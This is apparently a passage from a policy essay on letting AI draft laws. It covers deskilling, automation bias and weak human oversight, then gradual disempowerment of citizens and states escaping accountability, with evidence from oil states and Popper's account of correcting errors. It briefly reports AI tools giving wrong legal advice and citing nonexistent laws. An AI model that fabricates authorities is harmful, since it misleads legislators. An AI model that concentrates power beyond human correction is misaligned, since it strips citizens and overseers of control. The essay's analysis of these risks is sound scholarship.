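A review is worth doing if it costs less than *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that a draft is faulty, *d* the chance that the reviewer spots the fault, and *L* the harm the fault would do. Suppose a serious fault costs the public £500,000, a two-day review costs £1,000, and a practised lawyer spots 80 per cent of faults. If one draft in 50 is faulty, a review saves £8,000 on average (0.02 × 0.8 × £500,000). If only one in 500 is faulty, a review saves £800 on average, less than it costs. On the figures it has, the office would then be right to stop close reading.

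But lawyers who only skim get worse at finding faults. Suppose that after ten years even a full review would catch only 20 per cent of them, and a bad update then pushes the fault rate back to one in 50. A full review would then be worth £2,000, so it would pay for itself again, but it would miss four faults out of five. The office would also be slow to learn that the rate had risen, because it would no longer know the rate from its own close reading and would have to wait for complaints from drivers and bus companies.

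Fear of blame can also discourage lawyers from rejecting drafts. A lawyer who rejects one has to delay the regulation and explain why she knows better than a system that is right 499 times out of 500. If she is wrong, the delay is her fault, whereas if she approves a bad draft, she shares the blame with her colleagues and the company that supplied the system. After some years of this, the lawyers' oversight is nominal and they approve drafts by default, though nobody chose to give the AI system more authority. Success could therefore lead to more delegation, as the argument's second premise holds, without any change in the rules.

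### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in chemical plants and cockpits. She pointed out that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the rest. The operators must then watch the machine and take over when it fails. An expert who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again, but has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

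In the minister's office, the AI system would be best at routine rules on parking signs and licence fees. The lawyers would keep the rare hard cases, such as an emergency rule for a new kind of vehicle after a fatal crash, but they used to prepare for those by writing dozens of ordinary rules. Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so a training course without practical exercises would not replace it. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have. The minister's first four lawyers are in the same position as those people, because they learned by writing the rules themselves.

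Watching is difficult too. According to research Bainbridge cited, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A lawyer can presumably tick the boxes on a sign-off form just as inattentively. An automatic alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A ministry that used a second AI system to check the first would have the same problem.

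Bainbridge thought the worst problem was that companies install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. She called this "an impossible task", because the operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. Her claim is too strong for legislation. Finding a contradiction between two statutes may take a week, but once someone has pointed it out, another lawyer can confirm it in minutes. Lawyers also have days to think, whereas a pilot may have seconds, so Bainbridge's points about memory and practice apply to lawyers much better than her points about speed.

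Casner and colleagues (2014) later tested some of these ideas on airline pilots in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse. The sample is small, but drafting a regulation is nearly all mental work, so the result suggests that the minister's lawyers could lose skill if AI does the drafting. It also suggests that reviewers who stay mentally engaged may keep much of their skill.

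### Trusting the output too much

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output too readily, is different from deskilling, although both can lead to the same bad regulation. An excellent lawyer in a hurry may approve a clause she would never have written herself. A trainee who has never drafted anything may distrust every clause and still be unable to say what is wrong with it. More time would help the lawyer immediately, but the trainee needs years of practice.

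Deskilling probably makes automation bias worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 20 per cent for the least experienced and 45 per cent for the most experienced.

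Warning people about the problem may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy.

People can also trust a good system too little. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76 per cent, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors evidently missed most of the benefit, either because they overruled good answers or because they asked poor questions. A ministry whose lawyers routinely rewrote sound drafts would lose some of the gain in policy quality that had justified the system.

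### Doctors working without the AI again

The most direct tests of whether people lose skill by relying on AI come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps before they can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen. Researchers can measure a doctor's skill by how often the doctor finds polyps without the AI.

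A Polish study from 2025 attracted the most attention. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises its comparison of colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had 28 years of experience on average, found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of AI use, and found no significant change in their unaided work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three young doctors who had trained with AI with three who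 had not. When all six later worked without AI, those who had trained with it found more adenomas.

| Study | Doctors | Unaided detection without earlier AI use | Unaided detection after AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study, summarised by Zhou | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |
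| Orzeszko and colleagues | 3 trained without AI, 3 with it | 30.3% | 35.5% |

The Norwegian percentages are for polyps of at least 5 millimetres, while those from the other two studies are for adenomas, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The rise among the less experienced Norwegian doctors almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

The Polish result would be alarming if it held up, because the doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth within months. Their detection of more advanced adenomas did not fall, however. The study also did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, and the two groups differed in sex and in the use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but others may remain. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Perhaps they had come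 to wait for the marks on the screen and looked less carefully when there were none. That would be a loss of attention more than of knowledge, and might be quick to reverse.

The Norwegian trial used a comparison planned in advance and covered 5,013 examinations. Its results for experienced doctors are consistent with a modest loss of skill, but hardly with one as large as the Polish study found. However, the trial would have missed a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. Its last period also lasted months, so the average could hide the loss of a habit that doctors regained within weeks.

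Orzeszko and colleagues offer a plausible reason why AI might improve skill. The doctors who had trained with it spent about a minute longer on each inspection, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. But each group had only three doctors, so the AI group may simply have had better ones. Together, the studies do not establish that experienced professionals lose skill within months of starting to use AI, and none lasted long enough to test what happens over a career.

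### Students and other learners

Experiments on reasoning test something closer to a young official's work, and their results are more worrying. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised some students' practice grades by 48 per cent, and a tutor with instructions designed to protect learning raised others' by 127 per cent. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had either tool. The tutor largely avoided this harm.

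Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost access to it without warning and had to do three more problems alone. The others worked without AI throughout.

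| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved by those who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by those who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment screened people with an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could easily have been due to chance.

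How people used the AI seems to affect how well they did later without it. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

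Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that the effect might not last even a few hours. Pay didn't depend on correct answers either, so some participants may just have been annoyed at losing the help. An official whose job is at stake would probably try harder. In these experiments, unlike the colonoscopy studies of experienced doctors, the people who used AI missed practice that the others were getting. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a junior lawyer who asks a chatbot for a finished clause every day than about her supervisor, who wrote clauses for twenty years before the chatbot existed.

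### Officials and judges who receive algorithmic advice

Some governments have given officials algorithmic advice for years, and the officials do not always approve all of it, though clerks in Poland's job centres came close. From 2014 an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get, and clerks could change the result. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The rate alone does not show whether the clerks agreed with nearly every result, lacked the time to question it, or feared having to justify a change. The clerks' power to override results did not settle the complaints, and Poland abandoned the system in 2019 after its human rights commissioner had challenged it in the Constitutional Tribunal.

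In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials did much better. Staff on a child-welfare hotline there use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff had taken the calls and could look up the family's records, which gave them their own reasons to doubt a score. They had also learned the job before the score existed. The minister's lawyers start with both advantages, but a recruit who joins ten years later and knows a regulation only from the AI system's summary has neither.

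Experiments also cast doubt on the idea that officials defer more to algorithms than to human experts. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and neither were the 1,345 civil servants in a third experiment. A recent scandal over an algorithm used in Dutch childcare benefits may have made the civil servants more wary than usual. The comparison also doesn't show whether people followed both kinds of advice too readily.

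A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed their practice at first but gradually returned to their old habits. Here, fear of blame may have led judges to depart from the algorithm rather than follow it, since the press is likely to report a crime committed by someone a judge released. An official's incentive to approve an AI system's output therefore depends on which mistake the public would notice. A fatal accident caused by a bad rule could make the transport ministry's lawyers overcautious for years.

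Many laws treat a human reviewer as a sufficient safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies make things worse by creating a false sense of security and letting agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the human reviewer. For example, a government could defend a poor AI drafting system by pointing out that a lawyer had signed every regulation.

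The Allegheny case suggests that oversight can work when reviewers have their own information and skill. It is still compatible with Green's main recommendation that agencies be required to show evidence that their reviewers can do the job before adopting an algorithm. Agencies would need to retest reviewers over time, because those who pass at first may not pass years later.

### Legislators and their staff

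The law professors Ryan Calo and Cary Coglianese both warned NPR about overreliance on AI. Calo feared a "de-skilling" of lawmakers, while Coglianese worried more about their judgement. He said legislators who rely on AI too much may stop probing and questioning and "start to abdicate to AI tools". He also told McQue that fast, polished output could seduce policymakers, since language models tend not to show how uncertain their answers are. This worry is partly about automation bias, which could affect a legislator within the first week of using AI.

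The European Parliament has already seen how long it can take to check AI's work. At an event there on 4 November 2026, its secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a member who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove the advice wrong, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*. Parliament officials also worry about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that do not exist.

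This anecdote suggests that checking an AI's answer can take far longer than asking for it. It is not evidence of deskilling, because the lawyers did find the mistake and the member may never have been able to. If one lawyer needed two days for each doubtful answer, a team of ten could check 25 a week, while 700 members with chatbots could produce that many in a morning. The lawyers would then have to skim, even if they had lost no skill. AI could relieve some of this pressure, and Chiocchetti said it can help staff sort through thousands of amendments.

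Less worried observers reply that legislators have little drafting skill to lose, since staff and lobbyists already do much of it. Calo himself similarly told McQue that senior staff vet the interns' first drafts before the members look at them. With so many chances to edit, he saw no "cause for panic".

The reply is persuasive about the members, but the same problem arises with their staff. A legislator who relies on a good parliamentary lawyer can ask that lawyer why a clause is there, and the parliament keeps the skill. The senior staff who vet drafts today learned by writing bad ones as interns. If AI writes the first drafts, a parliament may save money on junior staff for fifteen years before it runs short of people who can vet drafts. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, sees the same danger in replacing entry-level lawyers and called it "very cannibalistic". In legislatures like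 hers, where members have no paid staff, there may be nobody to vet drafts even now.

Losing these people could also make it harder for lawmakers to depart from past practice. Calo notes that language models learn from existing laws, so their drafts may follow past practice even when lawmakers want something different. Skilled drafters could write an unusual clause themselves, but a parliament without them might have to accept the usual version, or might not realise that there was an alternative. Better models will probably produce unusual drafts on request, but somebody will still need to know what to ask for.

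Calo and Coglianese were predicting, and neither cited a measurement of legislators' skill. The studies of doctors, students and officials did not measure this either, so for now the claim that AI erodes skill in legislatures rests on analogy. Coglianese suggests asking trained people and language models to look for errors in the same draft legislation and comparing the results. A parliament's drafting office could use a similar test to see whether its lawyers were getting worse. It could test them every year without AI, on bills of similar difficulty, starting before they came to depend on AI.

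## Whether a state that needs its people less still answers to them

A government can ignore a lawyer who finds every fault in an AI-written bill, and it can ignore a well-informed public, as Flint's emergency manager did. The third premise could therefore prove true because people lost leverage over the government, even if citizens and officials kept all their current skills.

In August 1980 workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk stopped work, and within three weeks Poland's communist government agreed to allow independent unions. The strikers had no free elections, but they had leverage because the government needed the ships and strikes were spreading to other industries. In December 1981, however, the government declared martial law and suppressed Solidarity with soldiers and police who obeyed their orders. Being needed improves people's chances of winning concessions but doesn't guarantee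 that they will win or keep them, and a lot depends on what the security forces do.

A strike puts less pressure on a government whose revenue depends less on people's work. Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, £80 billion of which depends on people's work, and a general strike would cut that part by a tenth. The strike would cost the government £8 billion and meeting the strikers' demand would cost £5 billion, so it would save money by giving way. If only £10 billion depended on people's work, the same strike would cost £1 billion, and the government could wait for it to end. The strikers would then have to rely on voting the government out.

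*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have stayed roughly in line with what people want partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this dependence may matter more than voting. It suggests that people overlook this dependence because no society has ever been without it. Following the historian Charles Tilly, it argues that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. It cites South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed after two generations. Those cases fit the theory, but Cuba has educated its people well for over sixty years and is still a one-party state.

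### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Kulveit and colleagues describe three channels through which AI could weaken this dependence, the first of which is tax. Most governments rely largely on taxes that come from people's work, so they gain when people are healthy, trained and employed. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, governments would rely on taxes from AI profits instead, and spending on schools would no longer pay for itself.

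A state's reliance on soldiers and police also gives the public some influence over it. A government that mistreats them, or the families and towns they come from, risks a coup or a mutiny. Individuals can also refuse orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Replacing soldiers and police with autonomous weapons would weaken this check, because the weapons have no relatives among the people they are used against. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a state break up unrest before it grew large enough to matter.

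The legal system is the channel closest to delegated lawmaking. People write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use discretion at each step, such as when a clerk accepts a late form or a judge reads a harsh clause narrowly. If AI took over much of this work, the law could become so complex that citizens needed an AI system to tell them what it required. Most citizens have never drafted laws, so they have no such work to withhold from the state. They would mainly lose officials who might take their side, and rules they could understand well enough to dispute. Some people would gain, because discretion also lets officials take bribes and favour their friends.

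### Why governments would adopt it anyway

This can happen even if nobody wants weaker citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry to push states towards AI, since a country that relies on human analysts and pilots may fall behind one that doesn't. AI systems can also work around the clock, apply new rules almost immediately and, in the long run, cost less than officials. They also offer rulers more control, because an AI system that the government fully controls will not build its own power base, take bribes or challenge an order on grounds of conscience.

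Albania's prime minister promoted his virtual minister to the public by promising that it would be incorruptible. But an AI official that cannot disobey would also carry out a human minister's unlawful orders. Developers could train AI systems to refuse such orders, and citizens would then depend on how well the developers had done it and on who could change the training.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account treats society as passive. It includes feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. Jedlička points to the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the US screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge.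 For example, the European Union's tradition of protecting workers could soften the shock, while China's Communist Party could control both the technology and the public debate about it.

This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. The examples also suggest that resistance works better early, because people will have less labor to withhold once AI has taken over most of the work. The screenwriters could stop production because the studios still needed their scripts, whereas the loom-breakers, as Jedlička acknowledges, had little lasting direct effect.

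### A well-run state whose elections decide little

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, life in the state might be very good, with less crime and petty corruption, higher tax revenue and better public services. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards need more AI to understand what they are overseeing. People "even vote for their preferences", yet the important decisions no longer have much to do with citizens or even politicians.

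A woman in such a state might want the government to reopen a railway line. Her street is safe and her hospital is excellent. All four parties standing for election took their transport policy from the same advisory system, and none proposes reopening the line. No official has the discretion to help her. If every passenger in the region went on strike, the government would lose little revenue. She has lost none of her rights, and by most measures of policy quality she is better off than her parents were.

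Absolute disempowerment is much worse. The state pursues its own survival and treats people as a threat. People lose basic freedoms and can no longer understand the law, and officials come to see human decisions as a source of error to remove.

The step from the relative case to the absolute one is the least convincing part of the account. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state which needs its people less would lose less by taking away their rights, but that alone would not give it a reason to do so. If AI raised the revenue of the government in the earlier example tenfold, the £5 billion demand would cost it half a per cent of its income, and mild goodwill might be enough for it to agree. Rulers would need something to gain from turning on their people, such as land and energy for more computing, or safety from rivals.

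The paper makes a better argument about redistribution. If machines do the work, the obvious way to protect people is for the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. A government could punish a troublesome region by cutting payments to the people who live there.

### What oil has done to democracy

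Some states, which political scientists call rentier states, already live on money their people did little to produce. Most of them sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need their citizens less. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, draws the same parallel but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly prosperous. It also leaves out the more relevant possibility that a state can be generous to its people without answering to them.

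*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) started the statistical debate. It covered 113 states from 1971 to 1997, each scored from 0 to 10 for democracy. Ross tested whether oil exports predicted a state's score five years later, after allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier score. For each percentage point of national income that came from oil exports, the later score was about 0.035 points lower. For a state as reliant on oil as Kuwait, where oil exports were about 46 per cent of national income, the difference was roughly 1.5 points.

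Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the idea of leverage fairly well, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them or to private firms, while oil production needs few workers and its revenue goes directly to the state.

Ross found less support for the idea that taxation itself makes governments accountable. States that relied more on personal and company taxes were more democratic a year later, but the link faded when he looked two or three years ahead. The effect of government spending lasted longer, which suggests that oil states may keep people quiet more by spending money on them than by not taxing them. States with more oil wealth also tended to spend more on their militaries.

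However, oil-rich countries differ from others in ways that may explain both their politics and their reliance on oil. One way to deal with this is to compare each country only with itself as its oil income changes. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, a result he reported in a footnote.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) on this kind of comparison, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on these resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

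Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. One was that Haber and Menaldo based their figure of 45 on the fact that most resource-rich countries became more democratic over time, but most other countries did too, and faster. The resource-rich countries might also have democratised faster without their resources, so the figure doesn't show that resource wealth was harmless.

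Their other objection is about timing. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Those countries' governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to offer better terms.

| Period | Rate at which countries became democracies |
|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | Almost the same for oil producers and other countries |
| After 1980 | More than twice as high for other countries as for producers of at least $100 of oil per person |
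| After 1980, larger producers only | Five times as high for other countries as for producers of at least $500 of oil per person |

The effect after 1980 held up even when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time. It also fits the leverage explanation, since oil did little political harm until rulers could fund themselves from it. But democracy also spread through Latin America and Eastern Europe after 1980, while many of the largest oil producers were in the Middle East. Some of the gap may therefore reflect regional differences rather than oil.

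Researchers still disagree about whether oil income weakens democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and freedom. According to work by Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbours, and the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Government oil income probably helps some autocrats stay in power, but not everywhere.

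The evidence from oil does not show what AI would do to an established democracy. Andersen and Ross's finding is about autocracies that fail to become democratic, not democracies that collapse. Ross's model also predicts much less harm in richer countries. If a country of 20 million people began to export $10 billion of oil a year, its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points at an income of $800 per person and by 0.16 at $8,000.

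Norway is the usual example of a country that became rich from oil and stayed democratic. But its oil exports were only 13 per cent of national income in 1995, so its government still needed Norwegians to work and pay tax. Even the Gulf monarchies need soldiers, officials and workers, many of them foreigners. A state that relied on AI for all of these would need people less than any oil state does, so the evidence from oil could understate the danger.

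Kuwait may be the closest thing to the comfortable state that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Its citizens pay no income tax and receive generous benefits, yet for decades they had a real say in government through an elected parliament that argued fiercely with the government. They lost much of that say in May 2024, when the emir dissolved the parliament by decree and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

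### Votes, rights and people without leverage

The simplest objection is that democracies don't allocate votes by economic usefulness, so a retired cleaner's vote counts as much as a software engineer's. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on holding AI agents liable for harm, applies this point to human disempowerment in general. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for a loss of influence are political.

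That is true as long as governments count the votes and leave when they lose. Written rights also have to be enforced. Since 1870 the US constitution has forbidden states to deny anyone the vote because of race, but Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Economic usefulness wasn't enough to protect them either, since the South depended heavily on Black workers throughout that time. Rights and leverage seem to work best together. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black passengers, who were most of the bus company's customers, boycotted the buses for over a year from December 1955. The company lost a lot of money, but segregation on the buses ended only when the courts ruled against it.

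Pensioners and children are harder for Kulveit and colleagues to explain, because rich democracies spend heavily on both groups even though neither does much paid work. Pensioners vote, though, and the working majority protects both groups because almost all workers have parents, hope to grow old or care about a child. If nobody's work were needed, there would be no working majority to protect them.

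Foreigners in poor countries have neither votes nor much leverage over rich governments, and they receive far less from them than citizens do. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about 0.33 per cent of their national income in official aid. People care more about their compatriots than about strangers abroad, so a state that no longer needed its citizens would probably treat them better than it treats foreigners. But the aid figure shows that governments can give little when they act out of goodwill and are under no pressure.

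### Whether good AI makes leverage unnecessary

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts the paper's conclusion for a different reason. People need leverage over rulers whose goals differ from theirs, but an AI system that reliably shared the people's goals would serve them without pressure. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to a better-motivated AI "could be a grave mistake". Human owners would still receive the income from AI, and governments could tax it. He also suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests.

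Such an AI could help citizens a great deal by reading every bill, warning the woman who wants her railway back that a consultation is about to close, and finding the thousands of others who agree with her. That would make them better organised, which can win elections. But the AI would not give them anything to withhold if the government ignored the vote, and the government would have AI of its own.

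It also matters whose wishes the state's AI follows, because an AI that obeys whoever holds office strengthens them against everyone else. Davidson accepts that states would have less incentive to look after citizens whose work had lost its value, and that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether those few would lose power too, which he thinks is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. Whether they did would make little difference to most citizens, because the state would have stopped answering to them in either case.

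A loss of relative power need not be a disaster. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and that few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to many more people, and they still lived under governments that needed human support. Neither would be true of a whole population that lost its influence to machines or to the few people who controlled them.

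### Delegated laws and automated work

Most of this risk would come from automating the economy and the security forces. Letting AI draft laws would add less to it.

| What the state needs from people | What could replace it | Would delegated lawmaking replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Work, and the taxes on it | AI that does most paid jobs | No |
| Soldiers and police | Autonomous weapons and surveillance | No |
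| Officials who apply the law | AI agents that issue permits and benefits | Partly, if default decisions spread through the administration |
| Legislators and their legal staff | AI that drafts or decides the law | Yes |

Suppose one country lets AI write most of its laws while people still do the work, pay the taxes and serve in the army. If the laws start to harm them, they can strike, withhold taxes or refuse to enforce the laws. A neighbouring country bans AI from its parliament but automates nearly everything else. Its legislators may have little reason to listen to the public, even though they write every law themselves. Banning AI only from lawmaking would therefore do little to preserve people's leverage over the state, and the whole loss of that leverage can't be counted as a harm of delegating lawmaking to AI.

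Both kinds of change affect the laws that govern automation. A parliament will have to decide who owns the most capable AI systems, who receives the income from them and who can give orders to an automated police force. *Position* urges governments to pass its proposed tax while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. The tax would not restore that incentive, because it would make the state's revenue depend even more on AI. Legislators would therefore also need to settle who controls the money. These are the laws that AI companies and governments would gain most from slanting, and citizens still have the leverage to insist that their representatives read the drafts.

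## Correcting mistakes, and when an early gain is outweighed

A society could lose civic capacity, official skill and leverage and still have excellent laws if its AI systems never made mistakes or always corrected their own. The argument's fourth premise is that people need this capacity, skill and leverage to correct AI's failures and to adapt to changes in their own values. The fifth is that such failures would outweigh the early gain. Both premises depend heavily on how long a failure lasts before people end it.

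### Popper on removing bad rulers

Karl Popper, a philosopher best known for his work on science, wanted political theorists to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He thought that theorists since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule. In an essay for Der Spiegel, *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), he distinguished states whose people can remove the government without bloodshed from those whose people can't. He argued that it doesn't matter who rules as long as the people have this power, because a government that voters can remove has a strong incentive to keep them content.

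Popper's view doesn't require citizens to be wise or well informed, and it doesn't depend on taking part being valuable for its own sake. Like Schumpeter's definition of democracy, it therefore seems to allow a great deal of delegation, provided that voters could remove the AI system.

Getting rid of a mistake may take more than an election, however. In 1999 the British Post Office began to introduce an accounting system called Horizon, whose faults could make a branch appear to be short of money. Courts convicted more than 900 people of crimes such as theft and false accounting, often based on Horizon's figures. English law presumed that computers worked properly, and the Post Office told many of the accused that nobody else had reported a problem. The prosecutions continued after voters replaced the governing party in 2010. The High Court confirmed the faults only in December 2019, after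 several hundred people who ran branches had found one another and sued. Horizon was ordinary software with no part in lawmaking, but the case shows that a mistake can survive a change of government when neither party has recognised it.

Popper wanted the opposition to be as good and as strong as possible, because otherwise voters may have to keep a bad government for fear that nothing else would be better. If every party takes its plans from the same AI system, voters can change the ministers without changing the policy. Yao similarly argues that a democracy whose citizens could no longer understand, criticise or replace their representatives would be "democratic only in name". To avoid this, Yao thinks it is enough if some people can build the systems, others can interpret them, those affected can challenge them, and institutions can revise them, so not every citizen has to be an expert.

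### Votes, protest and dissent as feedback

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave a fuller account of correction in 2006. She compared three theories of why democracies might make good decisions. One relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right. Another holds that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers. Anderson preferred a third theory, from the philosopher John Dewey, who treated policies as experiments. On this view, a government learns from votes, protests and dissent how its policies have affected people whose lives it could not see.

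Her example was village groups in South Asia that managed forests, mostly without women. Women gathered the firewood, so they knew things about the forest and each household's needs that the men on the committees did not, and rules made without them worked badly.

The case for delegating lawmaking to AI depends partly on why democracy is valuable. If its merit lies in picking the right answer, a system that picks better answers should replace it. But if democracy is valuable because it lets a society find out afterwards that an answer was wrong, better initial decisions are only part of what the society needs.

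Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a hard test of all three kinds of feedback. The government's software spread people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared it with the earnings they had declared while claiming benefits. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then claimed benefits in the second half and truthfully declared no earnings, appeared to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight. More than 400,000 people received demands for money they did not owe.

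Voting did not stop Robodebt, which was still running when Australians re-elected the government in May 2019. Voters judge everything a government has done at once, and Robodebt had harmed fewer than 2 per cent of the population. Popper knew that majorities could neglect or exploit a minority. Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010) quotes his example of a majority of people under six feet tall who decide that everyone taller should pay all the taxes.

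The earliest dissent came from inside the government, and it also failed. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method might not be lawful, but the scheme went ahead. The lawyers did at least know enough to write the warning. If AI had done the legal work, it might have raised the same doubt, but a minister who dislikes an AI system's answer can reword the question, as an opponent accused South Korea's president of doing. A human lawyer can also resign or tell a parliamentary committee what happened.

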